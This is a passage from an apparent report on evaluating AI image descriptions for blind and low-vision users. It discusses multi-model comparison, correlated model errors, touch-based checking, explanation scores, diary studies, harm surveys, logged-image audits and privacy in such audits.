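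| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Total flagged | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| False claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

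The merged description and summary led participants to flag 4.9 times as many claims as a single description did, up from about one claim for every two images to between two and three per image. The 4.9 figure includes claims they flagged by mistake, but the number of false claims they flagged rose even more, from 7 to 63.

Participants flagged 5 correct claims as false or speculative with a single description, 17 with the list and 13 with the merged version. But most of the additional flags were correct, and the share of flags that were mistaken fell from 22% (5 of 23) to 20% (17 of 86) with the list and 13% (13 of 104) with the merged version.

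These counts are not detection rates, because the paper doesn't report how many unreliable claims the descriptions contained. Some of the increase may reflect the fact that nine descriptions contain more errors than one. If each made two false claims that appeared in none of the others, a participant with a single description could find at most two, while a participant with the list could find up to 18. A better test would have participants judge the same claims with and without the tool. The lower reliability ratings are similarly hard to interpret. The researchers chose difficult images, so a rating of 3.93 may be closer to the truth than 5.78, but the study doesn't measure which is more accurate.

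The tool changed what participants relied on. When they saw several descriptions, about 95% of the claims they flagged were ones on which the descriptions differed. When they saw only one, the most common reason for suspicion was a lack of detail (13 of 24 claims), although a short description can be accurate. One participant who saw a single description of a chart considered it very reliable because it sounded factual and contained no hedging, even though it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

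Comparing several descriptions can also reveal what one leaves out. One participant complained that a single description of medication omitted the dosage and ingredients, the details she wanted. If only one of nine descriptions gives the dose, the merged version should still include it. But participants often distrusted details that appeared in only one or two descriptions. One flagged a correct claim about Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it.

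When models disagree, a person can also learn which details to check with another sense. For example, the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, and one participant pointed out that he could have settled this by holding it.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. Thirteen found the list too much to process, since a screen-reader user has to remember one description while listening to the next. Because participants got the merged description and the summary together, the experiment doesn't show which helped more. Both also depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and if it left out the only description that gave the dose as 6 mg, the reader would hear that the descriptions all agreed on 8 mg.

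### When models agree on a wrong answer

One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about claims that all the models agreed on. How much she can rely on that agreement depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose three models read doses from photos, each is wrong 20% of the time, and whenever all three are wrong they give the same wrong dose. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of photos and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so they agree on 52% of photos. Of these unanimous answers, 0.8/52 ≈ 1.5% are wrong.

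Now suppose that half of each model's errors occur on photos that defeat all three, for example because blur makes a 6 look like an 8. These make up 10% of all photos. On the other 90%, each model independently errs one time in nine, which brings its total error rate to 20%. The probabilities are then:

- All three wrong: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%
- All three right: 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2%

The models now agree on 73.3% of photos, and 10.1/73.3 = 13.8% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

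| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Photos on which all three models agree | 52% | 73% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 14% |
| One model's wrong answers that another model contradicts | 96% | 49% |
| One model's correct answers that another model contradicts | 36% | 21% |

When the models share errors, they agree more often, so the comparison looks more reassuring even though it exposes only half as many mistakes. In both cases, the reader also hears many correct answers contradicted.

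More accurate models would reduce the risk but not the proportion of errors that get through. If each model were wrong only 5% of the time and the models shared half of those errors, about 2.7% of unanimous answers would be wrong, which is more than half the error rate of a single model. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.015%.

The best available measurements suggest that models share errors at least as much as the half-shared example assumes. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlated among 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. Models from different families had average correlations of 0.46 on questions about text in images, and 0.53 and 0.58 on the other two sets, compared with 0.44 between any two models in the example. With the measured correlations, 14% to 16% of unanimous answers in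 the example would be wrong. Correlations between models from the same family were higher, at 0.59 to 0.73.

Bugaud estimates that the 17 models provide only as much evidence as 2.5 to 3.6 independent models would. A simple majority vote raised accuracy on text in images from 82.9% for the best single model to 85.7%, but did not improve accuracy on the other two sets.

These correlations may overstate the problem for image descriptions. They show whether models fail on the same question, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Three models took the same blurred can of kidney beans for three different foods, so comparing their answers would have exposed the error. A faulty answer key would also raise the correlations, because it marks several models wrong at once. Bugaud tested short answers from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, not long descriptions from the largest proprietary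 models.

Studies of text-only questions have measured how often models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models are more likely to give the same answer when they choose from a few fixed options than when they write freely. But a digit on a medicine label also has few possible values, and blur may push every model towards the same one.

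*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) offers a partial explanation for shared errors. For six open models, Zhang blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Depending on the model and test, the probabilities barely changed for 40% to 97% of questions. Blurring also tended to have little effect on the same images across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang shows six questions that three of the models answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence.

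A model that ignores an image does not always make an error, and on one of Zhang's tests the questions with the least change sometimes had fewer errors. But if models with similar training fall back on similar expectations, they will tend to agree on plausible mistakes, which are also the hardest for a blind reader to notice.

Three runs of the same model probably share most of their errors, so if six of the nine descriptions support a claim, that may mean only two models support it. Five of the 15 participants preferred to hear which models supported each version, which is more useful here than a percentage.

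Such comparisons can also mislead developers who are evaluating a new model. If three older models read the dose as 8 mg and the new one correctly reads 6 mg, a BLV evaluator who trusts the majority will mark the new model wrong, because the comparison measures how closely the new model agrees with the older ones.

### Follow-up questions

A person who doubts a description can ask about it. *GenAssist* (Huh, Peng and Pavel, 2023) lets blind people who create images with AI do this. The user writes a prompt and gets several candidate images. According to *Beyond Being Accurate*, the tool then helps them check whether the images include the details they asked for, learn about details they didn't ask for, and compare the candidates.

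Chen, Iyer and Pavel point out that GenAssist addresses differences between images, not errors in their descriptions. It can still expose such errors by accident, when repeated descriptions or answers to similar questions contradict each other. Users can also compare a description with their prompt, but because the prompt records only what the image should contain, it can't confirm what is actually there.

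*ADCanvas* (2026) is a tool for blind and low-vision people who write audio description for videos. One participant noticed that an AI response mentioned a microwave that was missing from the automatically written script, and asked whether it was in the video. Two of the researchers checked the AI's answers to visual questions and found false information in 4 of 68 (5.9%). That is much lower than the 22% in the diary study of blind people's own photos, but the questions and images differed, and the count excludes omissions.

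A low error rate in a tool's answers helps only if the evaluator thinks to ask the question. A description that mentions a microwave in one place but not in another gives the evaluator a reason to ask, but "8 mg" on its own does not.

*Beyond Being Accurate* found a good way to make people think of questions. After the ten BLV makers had finished their clay replicas, the researchers asked them to request a change to the 3D model. Six then realised they didn't know whether the model already had features that might clash with their change. One, for example, wanted to add claws to a dragon but didn't know whether it already had some. Developers could find omissions in image descriptions the same way, by giving evaluators a task that uses the description before they rate it.

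Half of the makers also tested their understanding by describing a part in their own words and asking whether they had it right. The researchers suggest that an AI system could support this by describing each part in several ways, such as by its geometry, by comparison with an everyday object, and in relation to the body. If two descriptions imply different shapes, at least one is wrong or unclear.

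The study couldn't measure how many errors this method catches, because sighted researchers read from scripts they had already checked against the models. The method would probably work well for ambiguous wording, but it is weaker for misreadings, since a model that mistakes a handle for a spout could describe the spout consistently in three different ways.

### Touch as a second source

The makers in that study built their clay models from the descriptions, so touching the models would not reveal errors in the descriptions. If a description wrongly gave a dragon three legs, the clay dragon would have three legs too. A 3D print would be a second source, because the printer works from the design file. A maker who felt four legs on the print would know that the description was wrong. A photo contains no such file, so a person or an AI model would have to interpret it before a developer could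 make a touchable version.

The same limit applies to ImageExplorer, which Jaewook Lee, Jaylin Herskovitz and colleagues presented in 2022. It lets a person explore an image by moving a finger across a touchscreen and hearing what is at each position, with further layers of detail. *Beyond Being Accurate* reports that exploring images this way made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did, probably because a layout offers more chances to notice a contradiction. For example, the caption may say that a cup is on a table, but the user finds the cup in one corner and the table in another.

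However, a touchscreen feels the same everywhere, so the person can only explore a computer's interpretation of the image. If that interpretation calls a vase a cup, they will find a "cup" exactly where they expect it. Being more sceptical also doesn't necessarily make people better at detecting errors.

Maps are better suited to touch, because their data already record where everything is. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents TouchingSpace, which turns the surroundings of a chosen place into a map on a laptop's trackpad. A hum grows louder as the finger approaches a building or other place. When the finger crosses the place's boundary, the trackpad vibrates and the laptop speaks the place's name. The user can hold down a key and ask a question, which a Gemini model answers using the map data, the finger's position and, if necessary, a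 web search. Each point on the trackpad always stands for the same point on the map, so the user can check a spoken claim such as "the market is to your east".

Fourteen BLV adults used the tool to explore a map, most of them choosing the place it showed. Eight checked a spoken answer by touch, and ten asked a question to check something they had found by touch. One participant, told that a market lay to the east, swept a finger east until the laptop spoke the market's name. Another heard that there were four places to the northwest, passed over one without counting it, and concluded that it was missing. She couldn't tell whether she or the AI had made the mistake. Checking by touch can therefore also make a correct answer seem wrong.

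Before the study, the researchers asked the model spoken questions about three of the maps. Its answers matched the map on 83% of 393 scored questions. It did best on whether a place was on the map (98%) and on direction and distance from the finger (at least 95%). These are also the claims that a finger can check most easily. The model must have done considerably worse on other types of question.

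Users can discover by touch that the model has misread the map, but not that the map itself is wrong. If the map data include a café that closed last year, the user will feel it on the trackpad and hear about it from the model. Participants also checked answers against their memories. Five found that an answer conflicted with something they had felt or a place they had been to, and four of them stuck to their own view. One was right that a shop existed when the AI described it as online only. Another misunderstood a correct direction and trusted her own experience of walking there instead. Liu and colleagues didn't plant errors or compare the map with speech alone, so the study shows that people will check answers by touch but not how many errors they catch.

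### Scores for an explanation

A program can also check the answer and give the user a score. That score can't simply be the model's stated confidence, at least for small models, because *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) found that their stated confidence did not follow their accuracy as images became murkier. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model explain its answer and scores the explanation in two ways.

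The first score, visual fidelity, measures how much of the explanation is true of the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a clock on the building?", and answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

The second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer better than the alternatives. A program hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, then estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each answer. The score is the estimate for the chosen answer divided by the sum of the estimates for all answers.

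In one example, a model wrongly identifies the time in a photo as noon, and its explanation mentions a clock and the position of the shadows. Half of the details pass the check, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation implies noon with a strength of 0.98, but also afternoon with 0.72 and morning with 0.01, so contrastiveness is 0.98/1.71 = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is low enough to warn clearly that the answer may be wrong.

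The scores would be less useful for the medicine label. Suppose the model misreads 6 mg as 8 mg and gives the explanation "The label says 8 mg in black print". If GPT-4o also misreads the digit as 8, visual fidelity is perfect. Contrastiveness is low because, with the dose hidden, "black print" fits 6 mg as well as 8 mg. But it would be just as low if the model had correctly read 6 mg, because there is little else to say about how one reads a digit.

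He and colleagues tested the scores with crowdworkers on Prolific. The crowdworkers saw a question, a model's answer, its explanation and, in most groups, a score, but not the image. They then marked the answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. Each group of 30 people gave 300 judgements on 100 questions. For questions that sighted people had written about ordinary photos, showing the product of the two scores raised the share of correct judgements by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. It also reduced how often people believed a wrong answer by 15.4 points. Both figures exclude "unsure" responses.

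The crowdworkers' judgements followed the score, and renaming it "AI confidence" made almost no difference. Accurate scores are therefore essential, because users have no way of noticing a bad one.

The scores were less accurate for VizWiz photos, which were taken by blind people. On the ordinary photos, the product averaged 0.30 higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. On the VizWiz photos, the difference was only 0.06, and GPT-4o's incorrect answers scored higher than its correct ones. The researchers mainly blame the answer key. Of 20 highly scored GPT-4o answers that the key counted as wrong, an expert judged 12 valid. In the crowdworker study, showing scores still improved judgements on VizWiz questions.

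Crowdworkers who can't see an image have the same visual information about it as a blind reader, so they can stand in for blind and low-vision users, but only to test whether a score helps someone tell right answers from wrong ones using the text alone. They are better stand-ins than blindfolded website testers because this task doesn't require skill with a screen reader.

Tests with crowdworkers can't show how much blind and low-vision users would gain from the scores. A blind person who asks about their own photo may be holding the object and may know the app's usual mistakes, so they might catch some errors without a score. Or they might trust the app more than a crowdworker does because it has worked well for them for years. Crowdworkers also read the score at a glance, while a screen-reader user has to listen to it after every answer and might turn it off. The scores need extensive testing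 with blind and low-vision people, according to He and colleagues.

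## What trials in daily use can show

In a field evaluation, people use a tool on their own images for their own purposes, while in a rating study the researcher usually picks the images. Twenty raters might judge the description of a medicine box that none of them owns. A field participant photographs their own box to find out whether to take a tablet before breakfast, and the photo may be blurred or show the wrong side.

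In daily-use trials, researchers collect diaries, logs of photos and conversations, ratings given right after each use, and accounts of harm. These records show whether the tool met a real need, but they show whether its descriptions were accurate only if someone also compares them with the photos.

### Two diary studies by the same group

For *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues gave 16 blind and low-vision people an app to use for two weeks. It ran on Microsoft image analysis software from before vision-language models became common, and it couldn't answer questions. After each description, participants reported in the app where they were and what they had wanted to know, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and their trust in the description from 1 to 4. The researchers wanted the trust score to reflect whether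 a person would act on the description. Participants had to submit at least one photo a day, and the analysis covered 316 entries.

Satisfaction averaged 2.76 and trust 2.43. Two researchers scored accuracy separately, from 1 to 3, based on how well each description matched what a sighted person would perceive. The average was 1.95; 114 descriptions received the lowest score and 101 received the highest.

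More accurate descriptions tended to get higher satisfaction and trust ratings, but there were exceptions. One participant photographed a church pew, which the AI described as a wooden cabinet with a "white device" on it. The participant worked out from the wood and the colour that the pew held sheets of sermon notes, and rated their satisfaction 4 and their trust 3. A rater who didn't know the place would have found the description useless.

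Another participant wanted to enter a chapel alone and photographed it to check for people. The description mentioned nobody, so they concluded that the chapel was empty. They were right, but a description that left out a person in the back row would have sounded the same.

Participants took 38 of the photos (12%) to test the app on things they already knew. The researchers' statistical model estimated average satisfaction at 3.62 for entries whose main goal was testing or learning about the app. This was far above the overall average, although these descriptions were hardly more accurate than the rest. Perhaps people are more forgiving when nothing depends on the answer. Requiring daily photos may encourage such tests and so produce higher satisfaction scores than ordinary use would.

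The same group later ran the GPT-4o diary study, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues compare its scores with the earlier ones:

| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 20 |
| Entries | 316 | 551 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.76 | 4.13 |
| Trust (1 to 4) | 2.43 | 3.07 (converted from 3.76 out of 5) |
| Accuracy of first descriptions (1 to 3) | 1.95 | 2.91 |

The improvement is large, but the two accuracy scores measure different things. In the later study, the researchers gave a 3 to descriptions with no false details, a 2 to those with one and a 1 to those with two or more. "A kitchen counter with some objects on it" would get a 3 on this scale if it were true, but might have got a 2 in the earlier study for being vague. Part of the increase may come from the change of scale.

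Participants gave the newer app a low trust score (1 or 2) in only 26 of the 446 entries with a completed survey. The researchers, who had the photos, found false information in 45 first descriptions and 122 answers to questions. These counts aren't directly comparable, because one entry can contain several answers, but they suggest that many errors did not lower anyone's trust.

Low trust scores typically came from people who learned of an error immediately. One participant asked the app whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould on it and got the answer no, but a friend nearby saw the mould. Without the friend there, the participant might have eaten the cheese and given the app a good rating.

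The 22.2% error rate the researchers found also leaves out some bad answers. Participants asked 626 questions, but the researchers scored the answers to only 549 because they judged the other 77 questions unanswerable from the photo. The app often tried to answer even when text was unreadable, so it may have guessed at many of those 77 too.

### The Maryland study of Be My AI

In October 2026, Mirchandani reported in *AI can describe a picture* that a University of Maryland study had found Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific information they need. The study appears to be *Say It My Way*, which Maryland researchers and a colleague in Texas presented at a conference that spring. It followed 11 blind people, four totally blind and seven legally blind, through a laboratory session, ten days of use at home and an interview. The participants contributed 418 interactions,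 363 of them during the ten days at home.

The researchers studied how much control blind people have over the app's answers. In the diaries, participants' input had a median length of 10 words per interaction, while the app's responses had a median of 160. The app didn't let people ask a question with their first photo, so someone looking for their keys had to listen to a description of the whole room before asking about them.

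Participants reported that most interactions succeeded. The researchers sorted the 363 diary interactions into 286 short successful ones, 53 unsuccessful ones, and 24 long exchanges with mixed results. In about 16% of the interactions, the first photo lacked the information the person needed, often because the text on a package was out of view or unreadable. Taking more photos solved about two-thirds of these cases. A test with one fixed photo per question would either count all of these cases as failures or leave them out.

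Participants caught some errors using what they already knew. When the app gave "February 2024" as the expiry date of a bag of salad, the person who asked knew the salad couldn't be that old. Another participant heard that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90 and asked whether the price was $69.99. The app then gave the correct price, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had reprocessed the photo or just repeated the participant's suggestion.

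A few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as a microwave's control panel. These interactions could count as successes because the success figures are based on what participants reported.

The laboratory session also suggests that quick feedback can be unreliable. The researchers asked participants to find an exit door with the app's help and to practise giving one-word feedback. Ten did so, and eight of them gave responses such as "helpful" or "great", although some didn't find the description helpful enough. One person answered "helpful" even though they hadn't been able to find the door from the app's responses alone. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to stay positive about the technology they were testing. A developer who counts thumbs-up clicks could therefore overestimate how often an app helps.

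### A survey of people hurt by errors

Diary studies are too small to provide much evidence about rare harms, so surveys are a useful addition. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults between July and October 2025, including 1,070 with disabilities. Its main report, *The AI Quagmire* (2026), covers AI in general. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a supplement from August, analyses the answers of 622 people who use AI to describe images or read text aloud.

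| | BLV users | Sighted disabled users | Nondisabled users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 290 | 168 | 164 |
| Hurt by an AI mistake | 61 (21%) | 14 (9%) | 15 (9%) |

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users are hurt more often because they can't check a description by sight and because some use descriptions for riskier tasks, such as reading medical or financial information. Frequency of use probably matters too, because each description is another chance to be hurt. Of the BLV users, 51% use AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. The figures show that BLV users are hurt more often, but not that any one description is more likely to hurt them.

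One respondent asked AI for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and it told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". They realised this was wrong and decided to confirm such information with a person in future. Another used AI to help with tax forms and avoided serious mistakes only because they checked the information with a person.

Both people discovered the error before it caused serious harm, so the 21% probably includes some narrow escapes. It can't include people who never discovered the error, such as someone who blamed a cream for a rash they got because the AI told them to apply it four times a day instead of twice.

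Among disabled users, most of whom were blind or had low vision, 59% called the descriptions "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of nondisabled users. The two groups use AI for different things, so the descriptions disabled users received may have been more accurate. But the difference could also arise because people who can see the image notice more mistakes.

### Tests before release

Companies also run field trials before they release a product. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the model's risks and testing, describes the pilot of Be My AI, made by Be My Eyes. The company already connected blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Nearly 200 BLV people tested Be My AI from March to early August 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

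The testers reported fabrications and other errors, including a menu item that wasn't on the menu. OpenAI writes that errors became noticeably less frequent and less severe during the pilot, and that testers noticed better text recognition. But in its account of the pilot, OpenAI gives no error rate and doesn't say whether anyone compared the descriptions with the photos. The improvement may well have been real, but reported errors can also fall because the remaining ones are harder to notice, as the earlier formula for reported errors shows.

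Be My Eyes warned testers not to rely on the AI for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street. The warning was sensible, but if testers followed it, the pilot produced little evidence about the most dangerous errors. The survey by Garg and colleagues found that, after release, many users were willing to rely on AI alone for medication labels.

Testers were good at reporting restrictions they could notice. During the pilot, the system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of descriptions for privacy reasons. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes acknowledged that this frustrated its users. According to OpenAI, it received many impassioned comments about the importance of describing faces, and the two companies worked on a way to describe people without naming them.

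Be My Eyes' *Announcing 'Be My AI'* (2023) opened the test to all users that September, after more than 19,000 people had taken part. The company warned of occasional wrong answers, asked users to report good and bad experiences, and reminded them that they could ask a volunteer to check a result. A sighted volunteer looks at the image only when the user asks, so a log of the volunteers' corrections would probably contain few of the errors that sounded right to users.

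OpenAI also analysed a portion of the July and August 2023 traffic from a separate trial with more than a thousand testers. It wanted to see how people used the model to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs. About 20% of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image. The analysis helped OpenAI find risky uses, but it did not produce an error rate for the descriptions.

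### Usefulness and unnoticed errors

Trials in daily use give the best evidence of usefulness, because the person judging the description is the one who needed it. They also reveal problems that a researcher with a fixed set of images might not think to test. In the second diary study, for example, GPT-4o refused to read one participant's letter but read another's aloud in full, including details of their salary. Both participants could tell what had happened and judge whether the answer was useful without seeing the letter.

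Trials in daily use also show how errors affect users. A researcher can find a wrong seat number by comparing the description with the photo, but only the passenger can explain that it caused confusion during boarding. Such accounts can help people set severity weights, although they cover only the errors that were discovered.

Diaries are much weaker evidence about accuracy, because participants can report only the problems they notice, and how carefully they check can change. One participant in the second study gradually stopped checking the app's answers because it had so often been right. After that, the participant would have reported fewer errors even if the app had made just as many.

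The circumstances of a trial also affect which errors it records. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues asked participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which protected them but made serious harm less likely to appear in the data. In the Maryland diaries, 88% of interactions took place in familiar surroundings, where people can more easily notice a mistake. A few enthusiasts can also have an outsized effect on the results. In the second diary study, two of the 20 participants supplied a fifth of the entries.

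### Auditing a sample of logged images

A developer can find errors that users missed by having sighted reviewers check a sample of the logged photos against their descriptions. The reviewers need the photo, the whole conversation and, if possible, the user's statement of what they wanted to know. That statement helps reviewers identify omissions. If a user wrote "I wanted to know if I should take this with food", a reviewer can see that a description that left out the instruction "with food" failed, even if everything in it was true.

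The sample has to include descriptions that nobody complained about. Suppose users receive 1,000 descriptions and report 50 of them as wrong. Reviewers check all 50, plus a random fifth of the rest, with these invented results:

| | Descriptions | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by users | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Not reported | 950 | 190 | 19 | 95 |

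The audit gives a total of 135 wrong descriptions, or 13.5%, although users reported only 5% as wrong. By that count, users reported about 30% of the errors (40 of 135). A planted-error test produces a similar figure, but an audit measures it in daily life, when nobody has told people to look for mistakes. The audit can't distinguish errors that users missed from errors they noticed but didn't report. To do that, a researcher would have to ask some users soon afterwards whether they had doubted the description.

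Allowing for chance, 19 errors among 190 descriptions could reflect a true error rate of anywhere from about 6.5% to 15% among unreported descriptions. Users might therefore have reported as many as 39% of the errors or as few as 22%.

If the reviewers check extra medicine labels, they have to correct for this when they calculate the overall error rate. Suppose labels make up 5% of all photos but half of the sample, and reviewers find errors in 10% of the label descriptions and 4% of the others. The sample's error rate is 7%, but the rate in daily use is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 4%, or 4.3%.

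Developers can also run newer models on logged images and have reviewers check the descriptions. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of AI agents that operate a computer. Eight blind people gave such an agent 1,258 commands over three weeks, and the researchers then ran the same commands on four other models. GPT-5, which the participants had used, did best, with a success rate of 52.5%.

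Replaying a user's session with a new model works well for the first description, but less well for the conversation that follows. If the old model's description was "a box of tablets", the user may have asked for the dose. If the new model's description already includes the dose, that question no longer makes sense, and nobody knows what the user would have asked instead. A replay also can't show whether the user would have noticed the new model's mistakes.

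### Privacy and consent

Audits require strangers to look at photos of people's homes, letters and medicines. In the second diary study, 91 of the 551 entries (16.5%) contained sensitive content, such as medical and financial information or faces. Stony Brook Medicine's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025) notes that blind people can't always avoid accidentally including private objects in their photos.

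This makes informed consent difficult. A person who agrees to share a photo of a medicine box may not know that a bank statement is next to it. The Maryland researchers therefore looked for personal information in every interaction, told the participant what they had found, and asked whether to publish the interaction in full, publish it with parts removed, or leave it out. Participants withheld 10 of the 418 interactions, and the researchers redacted 43 images or texts. This is a good procedure for 11 people, but a company with 25,000 descriptions a day could follow it only for a small sample. The procedure also provides no way to get consent from other people in the pictures.

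Many users would object to routine audits. In the foundation's survey, 60% of description users said they would prefer AI to a person for reading sensitive information if the tool didn't save or share the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users preferred AI. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend tools that process images on the user's device. That would protect privacy well, but developers could then audit only the photos that users chose to donate.

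Donated photos would probably make answers look more accurate than they are, because people are likely to hold back sensitive photos. In the second diary study, sensitive content mostly appeared when people wanted to read text or have a person described, and questions about text and graphics also had the highest error rate. If participants had withheld every photo used for those questions, the share of answers with false information would have fallen from 22% to 17%.

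Redaction avoids some of this loss. Stony Brook Medicine describes a method called FiG-Priv that hides only high-risk details, such as account numbers, and leaves the rest of the image visible. On a medicine label, a reviewer might need to see the dose but not the patient's name. The method doesn't help when the user asked about the sensitive detail itself, since a reviewer can't check whether the AI read an account number correctly if the number is hidden.

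Removing users' identities from the log also protects them, but it makes it harder to warn them about dangerous errors. If a reviewer finds that the app read 6 mg as 8 mg, the user may be taking the wrong dose and needs to be told quickly. An audit of medicine labels should therefore let someone outside the review team contact users, and should ask for their consent to this before the trial begins.
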